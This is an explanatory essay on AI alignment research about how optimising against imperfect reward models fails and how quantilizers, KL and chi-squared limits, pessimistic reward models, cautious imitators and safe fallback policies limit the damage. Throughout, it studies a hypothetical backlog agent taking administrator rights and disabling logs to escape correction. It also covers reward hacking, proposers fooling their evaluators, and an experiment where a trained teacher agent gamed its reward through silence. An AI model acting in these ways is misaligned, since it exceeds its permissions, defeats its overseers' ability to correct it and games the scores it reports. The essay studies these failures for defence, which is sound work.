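Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p. The baseline is the average true value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest attainability.

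In a simplified case, the agent will face one of a million situations, each with its own set of possible outcomes, only 1% of which are safe. The designer has to fix the objective before knowing which situation will arise, so the objective must contain guidance for all of them. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes about 2.3 bits per situation. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

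That is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A choice between two plans carries at most one bit about someone's preferences, so meeting the bound with comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 million of them. This is about eight times the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used, and designers can also convey preferences through written instructions. A reward model with nine billion 16-bit parameters could store up to 144 billion bits. Meeting the bound wouldn't make the objective safe, but with these inputs the bound doesn't make a safe objective impractical.

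More extreme inputs give very different results:

| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^-6 | 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes |
| 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 10^-9 | 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes |
| 10^-100 | 10^-9 | 165 billion bits, or 21 gigabytes |
| 2^(-16 trillion) | 10^-6 | 8 × 10^18 bits, or a million terabytes |

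Marklund and colleagues have something like the last row in mind. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent, with all its future logs and data, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. If half of all possible logs were acceptable, finding an acceptable one would take only one bit. For this part of the formula to reach a terabyte, the baseline has to be about 2^(-16 trillion).

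### Testing the assumptions behind the bound

Such a tiny baseline could be realistic, since almost every random string of log data is gibberish. But a reward model could learn to recognise gibberish in general and reject nearly all of those strings at once. The theorem excludes this possibility because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome gives no information about any other.

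Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The bound then depends on how attainable a whole group is. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In their calculation, which assumes that each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, every outcome in a group is attainable in the same environments, so reaching the group is no easier than reaching any one member.

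Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in its own randomly chosen one-millionth of environments. At least one of them is attainable in about 63% of environments. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes, but nobody has measured where, and the bound depends heavily on it.

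The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes is unrelated to what the designer wants. The revised definition gives reasons to doubt this. People have shaped the world to suit themselves, and they evolved to need the oxygen that Earth has. Outcomes close to the present are therefore better than random ones on average. This protects less against a very capable agent, which could reach outcomes that look nothing like the present.

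The theorem doesn't cover scores based partly on the actions themselves. The company's score is an example if its 200-point penalty for unauthorised access applies to the act itself, whatever the result. Falling outside the theorem doesn't show that such a penalty works.

### Why a little search can still help

The same paper proves that a weak proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. The agent starts from a uniform mixture of the policies that do best without any knowledge of the world or the designer's preferences. It then maximises the expected proxy score multiplied by a number called the optimisation pressure, minus the KL divergence from that mixture. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy and some pressure give a higher average true value than the uninformed policies, as long as those policies sometimes differ in true value. Marklund and colleagues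 call this Goldilocks' Law.

In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. As the pressure rises from zero, the average true value at first increases at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance in true value among the starting policies. Suppose there are two equally likely starting policies, worth 0.6 and 0.4, so the variance is 0.01. If the multiple is 0.1, the rate is 0.001, and a pressure of 0.1 raises the average from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

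The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement, but not necessarily a useful one. It also applies to a conveniently chosen proxy, so a designer who already has a reward model can't infer that a safe pressure exists for it. Gao and colleagues measured curves that rise before they fall, which is better evidence that moderate search helps with reward models people actually train.

### Training a reward model against its own favorites

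Designers might be able to search harder if the score were low wherever the evaluator is likely to be wrong. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a reward model to score this way. They start with an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. For each prompt, a base language model writes 64 responses, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that response's score relative to the score of a response from a fixed reference model, while penalising the reward model for failing to predict the human comparisons. A response can keep a high score only if lowering it would conflict with those comparisons.

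They tested this by using reinforcement learning to optimise a one-billion-parameter language model that summarised online posts. A larger language model judged how often its summaries beat those written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty during optimisation | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
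| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, optimising the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries. The pessimistic reward model worked better without the penalty than with it, and the language model moved far from the reference without losing quality. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself. But the pessimistic model beat the ordinary model with a penalty by only 0.6 points, so the method's main benefit was removing the need for the penalty.

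The second task was to write positive film reviews. The true reward was available because the same model labelled the training data and scored the results. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best of the other methods.

The theoretical guarantee covers much less than the experiment. Best-of-N with the pessimistic model is guaranteed to do nearly as well as best-of-N with any other reward model, as long as the comparison data cover the other method's choices and the true reward is one of the functions the reward model could represent. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from its proposer, so the theorem doesn't explain the good result at a KL divergence of 114. That result depends on the reward model's pessimism generalizing to responses unlike those in its training data.

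That would be a lot to rely on for plan C. If C's prior is one in a million, only about one in 16,000 batches of 64 plans will include it. So training might never lower C's score directly, and we can't tell from summaries whether pessimism extends to rare and dangerous plans.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the evaluator's reliability separately for each response. They train a small network to predict the internal activity of one layer of the reward model, using responses that the proposer typically generates. The network tends to predict poorly when a response is unlike those in its training data. The planner subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the score and picks the response with the highest result. Adding the same kind of error to the score can drive exploration, and Yu and colleagues call their reversed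 version "caution".

The proposer in their tests was a language model with three billion parameters. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems that Huang and colleagues used, then tested it there and on two harder sets of problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
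| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the researchers report that accuracy with caution rises steadily with N, though these averages show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. Either way, caution avoids most of the loss. On the harder problems, the combined method's accuracy still declines, and the planner does best by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response. The evaluator added nothing useful there, so a better estimate of its reliability could at best lead the planner to disregard it.

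In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000. Caution moved it to 996th, probably because the predictor detected that it lacked the required format. A short, correct answer to another problem rose from 976th to first. Following the format is a useful sign of a correct answer in these tasks, but a harmful plan can also be neatly formatted.

A more accurate predictor sometimes made selection worse. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activity with about half the error of the small ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the small ones. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors could also predict unfamiliar responses, so prediction error no longer flagged them. Low prediction error therefore doesn't show that the evaluator is right.

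### Does the proposer come back through the score?

Both methods let the planner choose the highest-scoring plan, but the proposer helps determine the scores. Xu and colleagues lower the scores of the base model's responses and compare those responses with a reference model's. Yu and colleagues use the proposer's samples to define what is familiar. A company that replaced its proposer might therefore have to retrain either safeguard.

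These methods restrict the planner more selectively than a divergence penalty does. A particular long answer has a tiny probability, but it can be a typical input for the reward model and so avoid the caution penalty. Yu and colleagues criticise chi-squared selection for holding back unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly. Their method uses the reward model's internal activity, and Xu and colleagues' method uses the human comparisons. This information goes beyond scores and prior probabilities, so it may let a planner do better than Huang and colleagues' worst-case limit.

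Unfamiliarity is still only a rough guide to error. In the game drafts that Segan and colleagues studied, the evaluator was no less accurate on rare teams, so penalising those teams would have led to fewer wins. With the backlog agent, a penalty on unfamiliar plans could miss a dangerous one, because a small edit to a configuration file could be rated as familiar even if it gave the agent administrator rights.

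A stronger search can also look for plans that the penalty misses. When reinforcement learning put this kind of pressure on Xu and colleagues' reward model, the model held up on summaries. Yu and colleagues tested only up to 512 samples, which doesn't show how well caution would work against a search that adapts to it.

### Learning preferences during use

The impossibility arguments weaken if the evaluator can change after the agent encounters its environment. The information bound assumes that the objective depends on the designer's preferences but not on the situation the agent faces. Feedback during use violates that assumption. In the simplified case with a million situations, the designer would need to give guidance only for the one that arises, which takes about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million.

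Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could correct the agent while watching it work, or that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from the environment what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their resource model, optimisation can produce gains if the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, even under adversarial assumptions about how the agent behaves between revisions.

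*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Its system updates a language model and its reward model as new comparisons arrive, and uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to ask about. In the experiments, a larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional one that had learned from 200,000 collected in advance. The researchers extrapolate that a million comparisons would match a billion.

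Twenty thousand choices carry at most 20,000 bits, so the gain came from asking more useful questions. But the search wasn't unrestricted, because training kept the language model close to a moving average of its recent versions. Fresh feedback alone didn't make training stable either. Earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. Their test measured how often people would prefer the responses, so it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

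Theory also supports asking about the comparisons that matter most. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose questions about reward differences that could improve the policy. In their simplified model, total regret after T rounds grows in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a setting above zero. When β is 1, total regret grows as T^(2/3), so cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

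*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets an easier target than Skalse and colleagues do. It defines hacking as the case where the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired reward prevents this. A designer can therefore get a useful guarantee without an evaluator that ranks every possible policy correctly, though the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

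For the backlog agent, the simplest version would be to ask the company before carrying out a plan whose score is uncertain. If C scores highest and the agent describes it plainly, the company can block it with a single "no". This works only if the uncertainty estimate flags C and the person who answers understands what the plan does.

The question also has to be asked before the agent acts. Gradual learning works for summaries because a bad summary does little harm and shows the designer what to fix. But using plan C even once could prevent any further correction, because an agent with administrator rights can switch off the logs that would reveal the mistake.

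## How much harm can a limit to trusted plans prevent?

A company that can't rule out errors in its evaluator can restrict the planner to plans much like those that trusted people would choose. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans competent administrators would choose, weighted by how often they would choose each one. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with the same relative odds as in the trusted distribution.

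Taylor's example, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes, is a system scored only on how much money it makes on the stock market. If human traders almost never do things that cause crashes, a quantilizer that samples from their behaviour will rarely do them either, even though its score doesn't penalize crashes.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the score

Suppose the trusted distribution gives plan a the probability D(a). The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. All other plans get zero. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves as a lemma. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most

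Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a),

or 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The scores don't appear in the proof, so the bound holds even if the evaluator gives the most harmful plans the highest scores. The designers also don't need to know which plans are harmful.

If one trusted plan in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01, the risk per decision is at most one in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of disasters is at most 1. If the risk is that high and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Carrying out 10,000 plans drawn directly from the trusted distribution would cause only 0.01 disasters on average.

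Suppose the backlog agent's trusted distribution is the same as the earlier proposer prior, and the evaluator still ranks administrator rights (C) first, permissions (B) second and repairs (A) last.

| q | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A quantilizer therefore protects the company only if q is much larger than C's trusted probability. If that probability were one in a million and q were 0.01, the agent would choose B almost every time and C once in 10,000 decisions.

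Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap gets a higher average score, because a quantilizer already gives the best plans as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantilizer with a q of 0.01, but its choices average the 99.0th percentile of scores, while the quantilizer's average the 99.5th.

Accepting any plan above a fixed score wouldn't give this protection, because a plan to build a second AI that maximises the score would easily pass. A quantilizer can choose that plan at most 1/q times as often as the trusted people would, and they should almost never choose it.

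### How small should q be?

Lowering q raises the average score but loosens the bound on harm. Carey formalises this trade-off by splitting a plan's true value into its score and a part that the score omits. If the omitted part is never positive and averages −k across trusted plans, then the quantilizer's average true value is at least the average score of their top fraction q, minus k/q.

Suppose trusted plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is highest when q is √(2k). If one plan in a million causes a disaster that cancels out the value of 10,000 perfect plans, k is 0.01 and the best q is about 0.14. The guaranteed average is then 0.86, compared with 0.49 for drawing plans without selection. If the disaster cancels out the value of a million perfect plans, no q guarantees an average above zero, and the company would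 do better not to run the agent.

The guarantee weakens if plans can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half the trusted plans do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The trusted people break even on average, but a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 could keep only the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted distribution exactly gives any guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximising, depending on the numbers.

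*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there. If 1% of states are corrupt and observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0.9. A tenth of all states pass this threshold, and at most a tenth of those are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A maximiser could settle in a corrupt state and get no true reward. But visiting every state includes visiting the disastrous ones, so this version suits only environments where every mistake is reversible.

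Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Carey trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction, q, of the recorded demonstrations, which numbered between 380 and 3,835 per task. The quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with a q of 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The top 1% of its 380 demonstrations is about four games, which is very little training data.

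### What a quantilizer adds to the model it draws from

In practice, the trusted distribution would probably be a generative model trained on records of what people do. Critics object that a quantilizer adds little to what such a model could do at the same risk. With a q of 0.01, the bound on harm for one decision equals the expected harm from carrying out 100 of the model's plans. If failed repairs cost nothing, the company could try 100 of the model's plans and have a 63% chance of including one from the top 1%. The quantilizer has a clear advantage only if the company gets a single attempt or if mediocre attempts are expensive.

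The cap also rules out very ambitious tasks. If trusted people would find a solution once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to choose that solution reliably. At that q, the bound on the probability of a disaster that trusted people would cause once in a million attempts is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Defenders reply that a quantilizer is only meant to be safer than a maximiser, not than the model it draws from. That seems right, and it makes the quantilizer useful for tasks where people already do fairly well and mild selection is enough. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

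On long tasks, the guarantee also depends on what counts as one decision. In the six-step version of C, the trusted probability is one in ten per step and one in a million overall. A quantilizer that ranks complete plans with a q of 0.1 can raise the overall probability to at most one in 100,000. If it instead ranks the options at each step with the same q, it can raise the probability of every step to 100% and carry out C every time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the guarantee, the designers would have to apply the limit to the distribution of everything the agent does over its lifetime, which is much harder to sample from.

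The best source for the trusted distribution is also unclear. A near-perfect model of one administrator would predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A worse model would offer more variety, but much of it would come from the model's errors. Designers could instead ask what the administrator would do under slightly different conditions, such as seeing the options in another order. The variety would then come from the administrator, though some of the changes could make the administrator's choices worse.

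### When the trusted distribution is an imitation

Many developers use a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep a language model close to a base model that predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this limit can fail because the base model only imitates the people the designers trust.

Keeping a planner close to an imitation of a trusted person doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person. The simplest argument for this uses a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose a trusted administrator never takes administrator rights for the agent, but the imitation does so with a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the administrator from the imitation is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. A planner that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation, but its divergence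 from the administrator is infinite because it sometimes does something the administrator never does.

A model trained to predict what people do is likely to have this flaw, because training penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but hardly at all for spreading a little probability over things they never do.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be predicting the person's actions. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n), so that simpler explanations count for more, and updates the weights as it observes the person. They prove that once something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy gets almost the highest possible reward at a small KL divergence from the imitator, however careful the person was.

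The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Build a second program that makes the same predictions until a particular event happens, then searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward and follows it.
2. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, which it needs to describe the event, the reward and the search. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
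3. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the imitator gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability to the reward-seeking policy. A planner that follows this policy from then on has a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 100 bits, the imitator might give the reward-seeking policy a share as small as 10^(−30), so nobody sampling from the imitator would ever see it. But switching to that policy requires a KL divergence of only about 69 nats, which is 100 bits converted to natural logarithms. A designer who allows 0.01 nats per action has allowed 100 nats after 10,000 actions, more than enough for the switch.

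More training data barely helps. The data affects the bound only through the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extraordinarily slowly. The backlog agent will always meet simple events that haven't happened before, such as the first day of a new year or the first transfer to a new server. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

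The theorem shows that a harmful policy can fit within the limit, but it doesn't show that a particular planner will find one. The result also matters only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the best way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. And no real system runs Solomonoff induction, which would need unlimited computation.

### A teacher that learned to stay silent

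To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent that played a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the imitator. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies was, and that rating was the agent's reward. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence over a conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

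The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which the rating model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

GPT-3.5-turbo rated Mixtral's own transcripts better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. A policy that always does something the base policy does with a probability of one in 22,000 has a KL divergence of 10 nats from it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

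With a total divergence budget of 10 nats, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats it was more common, even though the longer conversations had a smaller budget per word. Designers should therefore limit the total divergence over a whole task rather than the average per word.

The experiment shows only that reinforcement learning can exploit a simple behaviour that a real imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-seeking policies are themselves simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it maximised the reward. The harm was also far from disastrous, since the teacher only became uncommunicative.

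### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities then add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help.

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
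|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | |
| Model 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.02 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

In this example, C gets zero because, under one plausible model, the person would never do it. If the set includes the correct model, staying within a given KL divergence of the cautious imitator also means staying within that divergence of the person. Designers can make the set as likely as they want to include the correct model by keeping more models in it, but the imitator then asks for help more often.

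The questions become rarer over time. An earlier theorem shows that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all steps, the total is finite. The probability can therefore exceed 10% only a finite number of times.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where catastrophes are possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility, much as Bakshi and Bose's scorers shared the same mistakes. The cautious imitator also gives up some of the benefits of superhuman planning, since it rules out anything the person might never do.

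### Which distance should the designers limit?

The problem in Cohen and colleagues' theorem arises partly because KL divergence uses a logarithm, so raising a tiny probability adds little to the divergence. To compare different limits, consider a quantilizer with a q of 0.37. Its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is 1, its chi-squared divergence is 1.72, and its total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of plans, is 0.63. Suppose designers use just one of these values as a limit, and C has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution.

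| Limit | Highest possible probability of C |
|---|---|
| No plan more than 2.7 times as likely (q = 0.37) | 0.0003% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.72 | 0.13% |
| KL divergence of 1 | 9.5% |
| Total variation distance of 0.63 | 63% |

All four limits allow the same quantilizer, but they differ greatly in how far they let a planner favor one rare plan. Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence by comparing it with total variation distance. They prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones the planner rates as optimal, even if the trusted policy is perfect. A KL limit does rule out any action the trusted policy would never take. But a cap on the probability ratio would work far better than a KL limit against a reward-seeking policy with a share of 10^(−30), provided the cap covered the agent's whole lifetime and not each step separately.

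Designers also have to decide what the distance compares. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for comparing the states the agent visits instead of the probabilities of its actions. Suppose that on the first of 1,000 steps, the backlog agent makes a one-in-a-million edit that gives it administrator rights. For the other 999 steps, it does whatever a trusted administrator would do with those rights. The edit adds 13.8 nats to the distance, but the average over all the steps is only 0.014, so the edit would barely count toward a limit on the average change in its actions. Yet the agent spends nearly the whole run in states that the trusted policy reaches once in a million runs, so the chi-squared divergence between the states the two visit is about a million.

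An agent that gives its temporary files unusual names may take very different actions from the trusted policy but end up in states that don't differ in any way the company cares about. A limit on actions restricts this agent for no benefit, as long as the designers leave file names out of their description of a state.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the score correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the trusted policy produces. If this correlation is r, the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, is at least

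(gain in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r.

The square root is the most that error can add to the gain in score, as in Bakshi and Bose's bound. The part of the score that doesn't track the true reward has variance 1 − r². If r is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, the square root is 0.6. If the score then rises by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. Like the earlier regret bounds, this guarantee covers only the average, so rare disasters are still possible.

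Experiments tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars were supposed to shorten everyone's commute, but the score measured average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but this link broke down when the cars optimised for speed. In all four settings, limiting the states visited led to a higher true reward than limiting action probabilities. Chi-squared limits were also easier to tune than KL limits and often worked better.

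Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a network to tell whether a state came from the planner or from the trusted policy. The network learns only from sampled states, so the estimate is least reliable for the rarest ones. If the trusted policy reaches some state once in a million runs, a few thousand runs won't show whether the rate is one in a million or zero.

### Handing control back to a cautious policy

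The designs so far always keep the planner close to the trusted policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that lets the planner move further from the trusted policy and switches to that policy only when danger is near. The trusted policy must be safe but may perform poorly, and engineers can train it from old data or in a simulator.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the environment works. If the total is below a fixed budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action. For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and the predicted cost before the penalty is 3. With a penalty of 2, the agent would continue, but with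 a penalty of 4, the cautious policy would take over.

The agent practises in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. Its reward at that point is a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn, so it learns to avoid the handover only if it can do better safely. As the agent collects real data, the model becomes less uncertain and the agent can take more actions without triggering a handover.

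Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. They assume that the environment responds smoothly to actions, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the cautious policy is safe from the start. Their method, SOOPER, was safer and performed better than competing methods on two sets of simulated tasks, and it also worked on physical hardware.

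In this design, the trusted policy doesn't have to produce good plans, only keep things safe from wherever it takes over, so a very capable planner could use it without the quantilizer's limit on ambition. But the safety cost is itself an evaluator. If the company's cost function doesn't penalise taking administrator rights, SOOPER will let the agent take them. Even if the function does penalise this, the predicted cost has to reflect the danger before the agent can switch off the trusted policy.

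### Evidence about rare acts

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution that is accurate about plans people almost never choose, and ordinary data include few of those. If someone checks n trusted plans and finds no disasters, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million plans with no disasters. With a q of 0.01, keeping the expected number of disasters below 0.01 over 10,000 decisions requires a rate below one in 100 million, and showing that takes about 300 million plans.

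A good score on prediction tests also doesn't show that an imitation is accurate enough. If people never choose C but the imitation gives it a probability of one in 10,000, its average prediction error rises by only 0.0001 nats per plan, which an ordinary test would miss. But a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could then carry out C in 1% of its decisions.

A learned safety filter doesn't remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies planners that pick the highest-scoring plan that passes such a filter. It proves that limiting how far the planner departs from its proposer caps how far the rate of wrongly accepted plans can rise above the proposer's, however many plans the planner draws. But the limit can't correct the filter's mistakes, so unsafe plans will still pass at the proposer's ordinary rate.

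The records also have to come from situations like the agent's own. If the company's administrators never worked on a machine where editing a file could grant extra rights, their records will contain no such edits, whether or not the administrators would have made them. An imitation trained on those records has to extrapolate what they would do on such a machine.

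## Should an agent's values shape which plans it considers, or only score them?

A quantilizer or a divergence penalty restricts a planner from outside, but within that limit the planner still favors plans that score highly. Alex Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, argues that an agent should not aim for a high score. Turner wants designers to build agents whose values guide their thinking, including which plans they consider.

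### The child who works for the grade

Turner criticizes a design in which the proposer's goal is to find plans that the evaluator rates highly. Suppose engineers who want diamonds build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, then train the proposer to find plans with high estimates. If the training works perfectly, the proposer will aim for high estimates. A plan can get one by making diamonds or by confusing the evaluator, so a capable proposer will look for both kinds of plan.

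Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, the boy wants to do whatever his mental model of his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, he wants to work hard and behave well. At first the two boys act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and the boy who cares about ratings notices that plans near the gym score a little higher, so he studies less. Once he is much smarter, he discovers that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who values hard work has no reason to do this, because it doesn't get any work done.

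The trick works on the boy's model of his mother, so he doesn't have to tamper with anything outside his own head. The argument would apply even if the score were defined as what Albert Einstein would think of the plan after long thought. The argument is about what the trained agent wants, not how engineers train it. They could reward a robot for touching diamonds and end up with one that wants diamonds and doesn't care about rewards.

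Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent proposer, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but Turner doesn't expect this to hold when the writer is trying to fool the checker. Simpler goals don't help, because a superintelligent proposer could also fool an evaluator of plans for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe. This suggests to Turner that the problem is the design, not the difficulty of defining human values. He makes an exception for evaluators that accept only a few plans people have written out in advance, because the proposer can't get any other plan accepted.

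### Using an evaluation without aiming for it

Turner later clarified that his objection applies only to agents that optimise mainly or only for the evaluator's output. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but they want a fun day. If their only goal were to carry out the plan they would rate as most fun, they would welcome a plan that hijacked the rating. One way to tell these two kinds of people apart is to offer them the highest-rated plan that exists. The person who wants a fun day might be curious about it but wouldn't want to carry it out just because of its rating.

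In Turner's account, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. On the hard-working boy's first day, his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in maths class and learn less. Because he wants to learn, he treats this as a problem to solve, so he asks one friend about a homework question and starts walking away. His values determine what he treats as a problem and guide his search for a solution, without him generating and scoring every possible plan for the morning.

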